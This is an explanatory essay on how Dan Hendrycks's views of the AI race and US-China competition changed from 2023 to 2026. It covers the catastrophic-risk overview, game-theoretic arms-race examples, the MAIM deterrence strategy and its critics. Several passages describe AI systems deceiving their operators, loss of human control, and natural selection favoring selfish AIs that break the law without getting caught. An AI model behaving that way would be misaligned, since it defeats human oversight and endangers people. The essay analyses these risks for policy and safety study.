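# Dan Hendrycks on the AI race and US-China competition, 2023 to 2026

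## The 2023 position: the AI race as a source of catastrophe

Dan Hendrycks is an AI researcher who co-founded and directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. Much of his writing for a general audience concerns the AI race, in which competition between states or companies pushes each to build and deploy AI faster than it thinks safe. In 2023 he and two co-authors listed this race as one of four sources of catastrophe and called for coordination to stop it. In 2025 he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which accepts the rivalry between the United States and China as a fact and proposes managing it through deterrence.

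Hendrycks became widely known on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. In the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. CAIS's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists scientists at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The statement does not mention a race, but Hendrycks did when he explained it. In Fox News' *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event*, he said the danger was partly that "we're currently locked in an AI arms race", and he hoped for international agreements or regulation. In CAIS's *AI Extinction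 Statement Press Release* (2023), he called for "global action" modeled on the cooperation that had reduced the risk of nuclear war.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) made the full argument the same year. It sorts the dangers by cause. Malicious use is intentional, such as using AI to design a pathogen or run a surveillance state. Organizational risks are accidents like the one that destroyed the Challenger space shuttle. Rogue AIs, systems that pursue goals against human interests, are a danger internal to the technology. The AI race is an "environmental" cause, meaning that competitive pressure drives people to deploy AI unsafely even though this serves nobody, and can do so without malicious intent or a malfunction.

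Two other terms recur in the debate. Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system or a population of them. In the overview, this can happen suddenly, if a system deceives its operators, or over decades, as people hand over one task after another. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The overview uses the word only in passing and never defines it, though its conclusion warns that AI could surpass human intelligence "in nearly all respects relatively soon".

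### The military race

Hendrycks and colleagues begin their account of the military race with lethal autonomous weapons, which identify, target and kill without human intervention. By 2020 an AI pilot had beaten an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, and in Libya a drone had probably hunted retreating forces with no operator in control. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that such weapons make wars easier to start, since a leader who sends machines does not have to explain soldiers' deaths at home. They do not regard the weapons as a catastrophe in themselves. AI-assisted cyberattacks can also be hard to trace, which gives attackers less reason to fear retaliation and means that a victim who guesses wrongly may strike a third country.

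The danger grows as war speeds up. AI can sift battlefield information faster than any staff officer, so a military that adopts it leaves its opponent less time to respond, and the opponent has to automate in turn. Eventually, militaries come under pressure to automate even the decision to retaliate. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not pass it on, but an automated system might have fired. The overview compares this case to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms reacting to one another wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. In a "flash war", one system's error would similarly trigger another's counter-attack, and the exchange would be over before anyone understood how it began.

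Both cases are analogies. No AI sat in the Soviet chain of command, and the stock market recovered quickly, as the overview notes. But the same mechanism applies to AI. Automated systems that each behave as designed can amplify an error when they interact. The overview's fictional story adds a motive for relying on automation despite this risk. Its generals know the danger and wish every country would automate less, but they cannot count on their adversaries to hold back.

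### Ten percent against ninety-nine

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate that motive with a hypothetical military leader. The leader estimates that making weapons more autonomous brings a 10 percent chance of losing control over superhuman AIs, which could lead to extinction, while refraining brings a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Because people who fight wars often see them as struggles for existence, a rational leader may accept the 10 percent risk.

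The paper does not calculate when building the weapons would look better than refraining, but the calculation is simple. Let E and D be how bad the leader judges extinction and defeat to be. Suppose that building the weapons removes the risk of defeat and that refraining removes the risk of extinction. The expected loss is then 0.10 × E from building and 0.99 × D from refraining, so building looks better whenever the leader judges extinction less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat. Somebody who counts every future generation will put the ratio far higher, but a ruler who expects defeat to end the nation, and probably the ruler's own life, may well put it lower.

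The threshold depends on the assumptions. The example assumes that loss of control always means extinction. If it did so only half the time, the gamble would look acceptable up to a ratio of 19.8. Building may also fail to bring victory, and if a state that builds still loses half of the wars that humanity survives, the threshold drops to 5.4. A government could plausibly accept a 10 percent risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even".

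The problem arises when the rival makes the same calculation. Suppose two equally strong states are heading for war, and each judges extinction four times as bad as defeat. Each state that builds adds an independent 10 percent chance of extinction. If humanity survives, each state has a 50 percent chance of losing when both or neither build. When only one builds, the other has a 99 percent chance of losing. The table shows one state's expected loss, counting defeat as 1.

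| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State refrains | 0.50 | 1.29 |
| State builds | 0.41 | 1.17 |

Whatever the rival does, the state reduces its expected loss by building. The rival's table is identical, so both build, and each has an expected loss of 1.17 instead of the 0.50 it would have if neither built. Neither gains any military advantage, and the chance of extinction rises from zero to 19 percent. With five such states it would be 41 percent, and the countries that took no part would face the same risk.

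Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the overview concludes that every state would gain from an agreement that none can bring about alone. It also argues that military superiority is not a way out, because rivals catch up and all are left at greater risk. It quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, who observed that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". The remark became more relevant when Hendrycks later helped to write a strategy built on deterrence.

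### The corporate race

Companies face a milder version of the same choice, in which they risk bankruptcy rather than defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Microsoft's launch of an AI search engine in February 2023, when its chief executive announced that "a race starts today"; within weeks the chatbot had threatened users. They also cite two older, deadlier cases. Ford rushed the Pinto from plan to product in 25 months, with a gas tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing, under pressure from Airbus, put a flight-control system into service without adequate testing or pilot training, and 346 people died in two crashes. These disasters support the claim that competition erodes safety, but they also show its limits, since courts, regulators and customers could respond after the harm was done. Hendrycks and colleagues fear an AI accident after which no one could respond.

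The longer-run worry is automation. A firm that keeps its human staff loses to one that replaces them with AI, much as hand looms lost to industrial ones, and in time people may depend on systems they no longer understand. AI research could also be automated. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine an AI that does world-class research, copied 10,000 times and running at 100 times human speed. On paper, that is a million researcher-years of work a year, and they think it could compress decades of progress into a few months, much faster than anyone could regulate it.

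*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* concludes from the two races together that a failure to coordinate and stop them "would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or another disaster from which humanity could not recover. The paper presents this as a view and gives no probability. Its best support for the ranking comes later, where it explains how a race worsens the other three sources of risk. For example, a company in a hurry spends less on information security, its model is stolen or leaked, and a malicious user obtains it. Haste also leaves less time to learn how to control the next system.

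### Natural selection among AIs

The most unusual part of the argument had appeared a few months earlier, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Hendrycks starts from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. If both hold, the most influential AIs will be selfish. An AI is selfish in this sense if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, such as its code, design or habits, at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

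For the first premise Hendrycks relies on three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated, and which do not depend on genes:

- **Variation.** Individuals differ. Many developers will build many AIs, and armies, companies and private users will each adapt them to their own purposes.
- **Retention.** Later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers build on existing models and copy those of their rivals, and even a model trained from scratch reuses successful architectures and data.
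- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread faster than others. Customers adopt the AIs that are useful, or that seem useful, and drop the rest.

Hendrycks bases the conditions on the Price equation, the standard mathematical description of how a trait changes in a population. Its usual form is w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz), where z is the trait, w is the number of successors an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors, which requires both variation and differential fitness. The last term measures how much successors differ from their predecessors, and retention keeps this term from cancelling the first. The equation isn't specific to biology, so it can also describe AIs. If deceptive AIs leave more successors than honest ones, and the successors resemble them, deception spreads.

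The central example of why selfish traits would spread compares an AI instructed never to break the law with one instructed not to get caught breaking it. The second has all the options of the first and some more, so it will tend to win in a competitive enough market. Among humans, reciprocity restrains selfish behavior because people need one another. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that reciprocity would protect humans from AIs that think hundreds of times faster and have little to gain from human help.

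One objection is that people, not nature, choose which AIs to copy, and they could select for docility as dog breeders have. The overview replies that developers under competitive pressure choose what sells, citing two companies as evidence. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and adopted a "capped-profit" structure when it needed capital to keep up with rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which also came to accept the need to commercialize. These cases show that competition changes developers' intentions, but not that buyers will prefer deceptive systems. Customers have good reason to stop using an AI that lies to them. The argument is strongest where the deception is profitable to the user or nobody can detect it.

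The argument also depends on competition. Hendrycks describes an optimistic scenario in which one trustworthy laboratory finds the key to human-level AI and supplies everyone, so that its researchers' intentions shape nearly every system. He considers this highly improbable. He also allows that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could prevent competition and so thwart natural selection. Without such coordination, the overview concludes, "AIs themselves" would win the race rather than any state or company, and humanity would be displaced as a second-class species.

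### The remedies, and the rival who does not slow down

To address the race, Hendrycks and colleagues propose safety regulation that would hold all developers to a common standard, so that careful companies no longer lose business to careless ones. They want regulators to act before a disaster. They also call for human oversight of irreversible decisions, above all the launch of nuclear weapons, as well as better documentation of training data and the use of AI to defend against cyberattacks.

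*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* proposes international coordination between states. The Center for AI Safety's shorter web version of the overview calls robust verification and enforcement "key" to such agreements. Without them, a promise to refrain is worth little, because the other side could build in secret and cut its own expected loss from 0.50 to 0.41, as the table above shows. The most ambitious proposal is public control of general-purpose AI. Nations could develop advanced AI in a joint project modeled on CERN, the European laboratory where many countries pool their work on particle physics. Members of the project would then not be racing one another. The overview does not explain how to persuade a distrustful power to join, or what to do about one that stays outside.

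The section on the AI race in "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" refers to nations, militaries and adversaries in general, and its historical examples of rivals are the United States and the Soviet Union. China appears once in the paper, in the section on rogue AIs, which lists it with the United States and the United Kingdom as a partner in a "symmetric international off-switch" for AI systems.

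An appendix answers twelve frequently asked questions, but none is about a rival who refuses to slow down. The closest is whether stopping AI development would require a global surveillance regime. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that advanced AI depends on high-end chips, which governments could track much as they track uranium, and that rising costs keep the number of developers small. This would help expose a state that broke an agreement, but they don't say how other states should then respond. In answer to a related question about shutting down dangerous AIs, they warn that nobody would have an off-switch for systems in the hands of malicious actors.

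In another answer, on the benefits of AI, the paper recommends delay until existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001 percent per century. The leader in the paper's wartime example accepts a 10 percent risk, ten thousand times as large, in a single decision. That leader is weighing extinction against defeat by an enemy who may not wait, whereas the case for delay weighs the benefits of hurrying against what humanity could lose.

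## The 2025 position: deterring a race to superintelligence

Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start with the problem of a rival that will not slow down, and ask what great powers will do when one of them seems about to build superintelligence.

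The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes the argument that if a state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would probably threaten to sabotage the project or actually do it. The rivals would lose either way, because a state that kept control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and one that lost control would endanger everyone, including its allies.

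Hendrycks and his co-authors call this kind of complete dominance a strategic monopoly. The most likely route to it is an intelligence recursion, in which AIs do all the research and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then grow until nobody can close it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defense of the strategy, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has discussed doing a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. A state that far ahead might find a way to cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and no promise of good behavior would reassure them. A recursion is also a likely time for humans to lose control of AI, since they would supervise very little of the process.

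Hendrycks and colleagues warn that competition could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind, by reasoning similar to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." They contrast this with the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set during the Manhattan Project, when some scientists feared that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Compton would have stopped if the chance had exceeded three in a million. A 10 percent risk is more than 33,000 times as large. The double-digit figure is a guess about how much risk officials would tolerate, not an estimate of how dangerous a recursion would be.

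### Hands-off, moratorium, monopoly

Supporters of a hands-off strategy want no restrictions on AI developers, chip sales or the release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. They argue that any rule would slow American companies and let China win. Hendrycks and his colleagues do not consider this a credible security strategy, because adversaries and terrorists would also get the chips and weights.

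They also reject a voluntary moratorium, under which states would stop development when their AIs acquired a dangerous capability such as expert hacking. Militaries want exactly those capabilities, and states would not trust one another to comply without verification.

Whether restraint needs outside enforcement depends on how much worse leaders consider extinction than defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* uses game theory to examine when a pause would serve a state's own interest, and cites earlier work that describes the race as a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers to hold back as long as its rival does, and builds only because it fears the rival will. The previous section's example of two equal states was a prisoner's dilemma because both judged extinction four times as bad as defeat. If they judged it five times as bad, it would be a trust dilemma, and at six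 times, each state would do better by refraining whatever the other did. The case against a moratorium therefore weakens if governments come to take loss of control more seriously.

The third strategy is to win outright. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues object that satellites would easily spot the project's facility and that an attack could disable it. They argue that the plan works only if China doesn't intervene, despite the risk that the United States will dominate it or lose control of the technology.

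### From assured destruction to assured malfunction

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose deterrence instead, and explain it by analogy with nuclear weapons. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), neither side attacks first because the other would have enough weapons left to destroy it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* expresses this as a threshold. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the attacker's loss from launching the strike. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If the strike has a 90 percent chance of disarming the enemy, any prize above about 12 justifies it. If the enemy's missiles are well protected and the chance is only 10 percent, the prize must exceed 910, so it is safe for both sides to wait.

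Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state cannot safely let a rival reach superintelligence first. It could not retaliate against a rival with a strategic monopoly, and it would also suffer if the rival lost control. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states sabotage a rival's bid for dominance before it can succeed, and the expectation of sabotage should deter states from making such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues believe something like this already holds, because the most advanced AI depends on huge datacenters that are hard to hide or defend. Their strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation, which keeps chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities from terrorists and rogue states, and competitiveness, which means building economic and military strength through AI.

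The possible responses form an escalation ladder, from espionage and covert sabotage, to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on datacenters, to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that faces one of the milder responses still has time to back down.

Several measures would make mistakes less likely. States would discuss which projects they consider threatening, so that nobody attacks a datacenter that only runs consumer chatbots. They would open their projects to inspection, eventually with the help of AI, and rely less on spies. They would also build large datacenters far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

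Deterrence is meant to gain time. If humanity later chooses to attempt a recursion, Hendrycks and colleagues want it to proceed slowly, with several states supervising it and a low tolerance for risk.

### An illustration: the leader's gamble under deterrence

The military leader in the 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues would face a different choice if deterrence also restrained the rival. As an illustration, this example assumes that deterrence cuts the chance of defeat after holding back from 99 to 5 percent. With E again standing for extinction and D for defeat, the expected loss from building is still 0.10 × E, but the expected loss from holding back falls to 0.05 × D. Building is then the better choice only for someone who thinks extinction is less than half as bad as defeat. Hardly anyone could think so, since extinction would destroy the leader's own nation as well.

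| Chance of defeat after holding back | Building pays if extinction is less than |
|---|---|
| 99 percent | 9.9 times as bad as defeat |
| 40 percent | 4 times as bad |
| 10 percent | equally bad |
| 5 percent | half as bad |

Deterrence can change the decision even when it is far from perfect. A leader who thinks extinction is four times as bad as defeat will hold back once the chance of defeat drops below 40 percent. If the rival races regardless, and sabotage removes the danger of defeat when it succeeds but leaves it at 99 percent when it fails, sabotage must succeed about 60 percent of the time to persuade this leader. Lowering the chance of defeat to the 5 percent in the illustration requires a success rate of about 95 percent.

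### Red lines and what rivals can see

Most critics accept that states would feel threatened by a rival's superintelligence, but doubt that the threat of sabotage would restrain anyone, partly because AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describe a "salami slicing problem", in which a country approaches superintelligence through steps too small to justify a war.

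Hendrycks has offered fully automated AI research as a red line. David Abecassis responds in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. He argues that this line would leave rivals almost no margin for error, because a recursion might be over before they could respond. An earlier line would be hard to limit to AI research, since a model that gets better at ordinary programming probably gets better at AI research too.

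Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which is long enough to intervene. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested this threat.

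The reply is convincing about precision. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, has since listed a similar counterpoint: Russia does not know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its drones, but the uncertainty still deters it. However, a recursion could begin inside a datacenter with no outward sign, whereas everybody notices when a power grid fails. The boundary is also getting harder to locate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point to the crucial role AI coding agents already play in AI engineering as a possible early stage of an intelligence explosion. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for earlier lines if recursion proves too close to superintelligence, so the objection weakens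 the case for their chosen line more than the case for deterrence in general.

Rivals also have to notice when somebody crosses the line. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could. (AI Frontiers, where Hendrycks is editor-in-chief, published both this criticism and the reply.) Spies can count chips and datacenters, but a better algorithm may matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with R1, which cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts, at many laboratories at once. And a government can use the same espionage to monitor a rival or to steal its secrets and overtake it.

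Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. It might also miss a real breakthrough. If each side knows the other could make these mistakes, both have a reason to strike first.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

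Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute the problem to superintelligence races in general. They argue that intelligence agencies will spy on rival AI projects and prepare to disrupt them whatever the policy is called, and that MAIM at least adds communication and verification. This is a fair point, but a doctrine that makes sabotage the normal response to a threatening project also makes a false alarm more dangerous. Their claim that MAIM reduces the danger depends on inspection methods that they describe as at an early stage, so Arnold's objection stands until those methods work.

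### Whether the threat is credible

Sabotaging a nuclear power is also dangerous for the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If US leaders expect that, they will ignore China's threats.

Three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reached a similar verdict soon after the strategy appeared. One of them, Mazarr, restates it in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that trying to maintain such a threat would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

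Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defense. They expect norms to change once governments understand the stakes, just as MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their example of prevention is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the case shows only that a great power will attack a weaker state's project. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity", though they add that Washington did risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply weakens this objection less than any of the others. Starting with mild steps makes the first threats credible, but a determined rival would also have to believe the threats of more severe escalation.

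It also matters whether sabotage would stop a project or only delay it. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the state regret even a plan that succeeds. Denial is usually more stable, but Abecassis doubts that sabotage could guarantee failure. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those within its reach. In tabletop exercises on superintelligence that Abecassis has seen, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing more slowly. Abecassis concedes that such exercises are weak evidence. If their results hold, a state facing total defeat would keep racing, and its rivals would have to threaten punishment far beyond its datacenters.

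The RAND researchers add that a state loses its AI program whether it stops voluntarily or rivals sabotage it, so it may as well try. The illustration supports this argument, because the threshold stays at half as bad if sabotage only returns a state to the position of one that held back, with the same 5 percent chance of defeat. In this example MAIM works by restraining the rival. To discourage the attempt itself, sabotage would have to leave the state worse off than holding back, for example by wasting its investment or risking war.

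Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races at all costs. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its datacenters, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Threats aimed specifically at recursion might also push it toward safer methods. These would be real benefits, but they would only slow a race, which is less than the strategy was meant to achieve.

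The reply is stronger against direct comparisons with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work and judge that MAIM lacks four of them and that the other three are uncertain. Their list includes knowing who attacked and being able to retaliate after a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM needs neither, because it aims to stop a project in advance, and the prospect of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who is behind it. The reply does not answer MIRI's checklist, which applies to deterrence of any kind and covers whether the deterring state can see the red line and has the means and the will to enforce it.

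### After the reply

Delaney returned to the subject after the reply and broke the argument into three steps, each conditional on the one before. Delaney put the chance that China would expect to be almost powerless if the United States alone had superintelligence at 70 percent, the chance that it would then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months at 60 percent, and the chance that Washington would then back down at 60 percent. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will slow AI by six months or more. The estimates are one researcher's judgments, but they show how moderate doubts at each step can produce a large doubt about the whole argument. Delaney kept this forecast separate from the question of whether states should want MAIM, which depends partly on how one weighs nuclear war against misaligned AI.

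Researchers at RAND have developed an alternative that reverses much of the advice. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to hide, disperse and harden their own. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening, which rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr replies, in effect, that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when peace rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, and seeks neither to win the race nor to slow it.

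The two camps disagree mainly about speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no country ever gains a sudden monopoly. If he is right, leaving datacenters vulnerable invites attack for no good reason. But if a recursion can turn a short lead into total dominance within months, rivals would fear a hardened datacenter most.

Rendall and colleagues agree with *Superintelligence Strategy* about the danger but doubt its solution. In an October 2026 paper, they conclude that a race would expose the United States to the risks of losing it, provoking a war that might turn nuclear, and losing control of AI. They see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence yet, and warn that American talk of a race could push it into one. They advise Washington to work on AI safety, alone and with others, and to share what it learns, as it did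 during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union technology to prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No state gains when a rival loses control, so such cooperation requires less trust than a moratorium. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. That would undermine MAIM, which depends on datacenters large enough for rivals to find, as well as agreements to restrict AI.

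## National competitiveness and China: what changed between the two texts

Deterrence, if it works, stops states from using AI to seize complete dominance but leaves them free to compete in other ways. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) urges them to compete in those ways, and most of the advice in its chapter on competitiveness is for the United States.

### Chips, drones and people

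When the strategy appeared, factories in Taiwan produced nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. China claims the island, and an invasion could immediately cut off American companies' supply. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want the United States to make AI chips at home in case that happens. Some of this was already under way. In March 2025 the Center for AI Safety relayed a report that TSMC, Taiwan's dominant chipmaker, would soon announce a $100 billion investment in American plants. But chip factories take years to build, so they offer little protection against an early invasion. They might also make an invasion more likely, because the United States would have one less reason to defend Taiwan if it no longer needed the island's chips.

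Drones raise a similar problem, because many of their parts come from China. A country at war with China could not expect to keep receiving those parts, so the strategy calls for supply chains free of Chinese components.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommend AI for cyber offense and for command and control, which is how commanders gather information, make decisions and issue orders. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues had been alarmed by both uses. They cited MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency program meant to block cyberattacks automatically, which might later have struck back without human involvement. They recommended AI for cyberdefense only, and left open whether it would help attackers or defenders more. By 2025 cyberattacks had a second purpose, as one of the main ways to sabotage a rival's AI project. The Time op-ed *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which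 presented the strategy to general readers, calls for "expanding our cyberattack capabilities".

The chapter recommends making it easier for AI scientists to immigrate to the United States, a policy that is hard to reconcile with secrecy. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a commentary on the strategy, Hendrycks (2025) points out that many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival nations, and that many others would not get a security clearance. This is one of his arguments against a Manhattan Project for AI, which would have to exclude some of the people who make American laboratories strong.

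The strategy would also impose legal duties on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf with little supervision. The duties would follow "the spirit of existing law", which already requires people who act for others to be loyal to them and to take reasonable care not to harm anyone else. The duties address the 2023 worry that a competitive market would favor AIs willing to break the law. Lawbreaking agents become less profitable if courts can punish their owners, at least where offenses can be detected. But American courts lack this power over agents that work for a foreign government, so the duties would restrain the corporate race more than the military one.

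### Rival, possible hegemon and partner

The 2023 overview mentions China only once, but China is central to the 2025 argument, first as a rival to deter. The op-ed in Time describes a scenario in which China is about to build a superintelligence that can improve itself. It argues that Washington might then threaten cyberattacks on the datacenters involved, and that Xi Jinping would do the same if the United States got there first.

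MAIM's logic applies equally to both countries, but the language used to promote it favors the United States. The op-ed quotes President Trump's description of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as a "wake-up call", calls for the United States to keep "a competitive edge", and describes MAIM as "designed to maintain strategic advantage". In an announcement from the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a spokesperson named Krovi recommended the strategy as a way "to ensure U.S. leadership". Such phrases may help persuade American officials, but they also give Chinese officials reason to doubt that the United States would accept the restraint it asks of them. That doubt could undermine MAIM, which is stable only if both sides expect to be safe when they hold back.

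In the chapter on competitiveness, Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that China could become a "unipolar force", a state with no equal in AI. An invasion of Taiwan could bring this about even without superintelligence, because the United States would lose its main chip supplier while China would still have its own chip industry. If losing access to chips could leave the United States at China's mercy, Chinese leaders have grounds to see American export controls as a bid for dominance.

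Yet the strategy also treats China as a partner in nonproliferation. A pathogen designed with AI could kill people in both countries, and terrorists are much harder to deter than governments. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks compares high-end chips to nuclear material. The United States benefits when Russia keeps track of its fissile material, and great powers likewise benefit when other states keep track of their chips.

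Hendrycks separates this from attempts to keep chips away from powerful states, which he calls "worth considering" but which are not the paper's focus. The two are hard to separate in practice. The export controls that Washington introduced in 2022 were aimed at China, and the commentary calls for stronger enforcement and larger penalties. China has little reason to help police smuggling if the same system catches its own companies. A shared register of chips would be easier for China to accept without a ban on selling it chips, but allowing those sales would give up some of the American lead.

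Cooperation has since made some progress at the highest level. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that after meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's account is short and adds little. Days earlier, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown. This suggests a shared concern more than a working partnership, since the two governments have yet to say what the guardrails are or how each would check the other.

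### What stayed and what moved

The 2025 text keeps much of the 2023 diagnosis. Both texts use Danzig's warning that military superiority does not guarantee security, and both describe 10,000 automated researchers working at 100 times human speed. Both also warn of a flash war between automated militaries and of competition that gradually takes decisions out of human hands. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues had already briefly suggested chip controls as a way to keep dangerous systems from malicious users. The 2025 text expanded that suggestion into a detailed program with ownership records, 24-hour camera surveillance of datacenters, and security features that some existing chips could receive through a firmware update.

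The remedies differ more.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The race | "A destructive AI arms race benefits nobody" | "A race for AI-enabled dominance endangers all states" |
| Military AI | Autonomous weapons may be an "on-ramp to catastrophes" | AI-enabled weapons are "increasingly essential for military strength" |
| Joint international project | Recommended, as "a single effort to develop advanced AIs" | A variant of the monopoly strategy, with little support |
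| Treaties | A main remedy, best with "robust verification and enforcement mechanisms" | Ineffective without the threat of force |
| Rules for developers | "Affirmative evidence" of safety before training | Testing and liability, without licensing |
| Chips | "Hardware, firmware, or export controls" against misuse | Tracking, geolocation and controls against "rogue actors" |

The clearest reversal is on military AI, though the 2023 story of the reluctant generals had already shown why it might happen. The 2025 strategy advises a government in the generals' position. It still recommends that states integrate AI into command and control "carefully", but it no longer advises them to hold back.

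The two texts differ less on treaties than they appear to. In 2023, Hendrycks and his co-authors already wanted enforceable agreements, but did not say who would enforce them or how. The later strategy relies on sabotage for enforcement. The "symmetric international off-switch" proposed in 2023 would have let countries deactivate dangerous AI systems together. Under MAIM, each great power can disable its rival's project without permission, though every use of this power would be a hostile act.

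In 2023, the joint project modeled on CERN was a way to stop its members from racing one another. The later concern is what superintelligence would do to countries that lack it, so the countries outside the project matter most. A project that included the United States and its allies but not China would look to Beijing much like an American Manhattan Project. This objection would be much weaker if China joined, but that would require trust between the countries, and the project seemed necessary because they lacked it.

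The main proposal for companies missing from the later text is the 2023 overview's requirement that developers prove safety before training begins. Both texts include liability, and the earlier one even suggested strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. But liability deters companies with the threat of paying after harm occurs, and no court could collect damages for an extinction. Testing can give earlier warning, which is useful if someone has the power to act on a bad result. Licensing would supply that power, but it would also slow American developers, which matters more in a strategy that aims partly at competitiveness.

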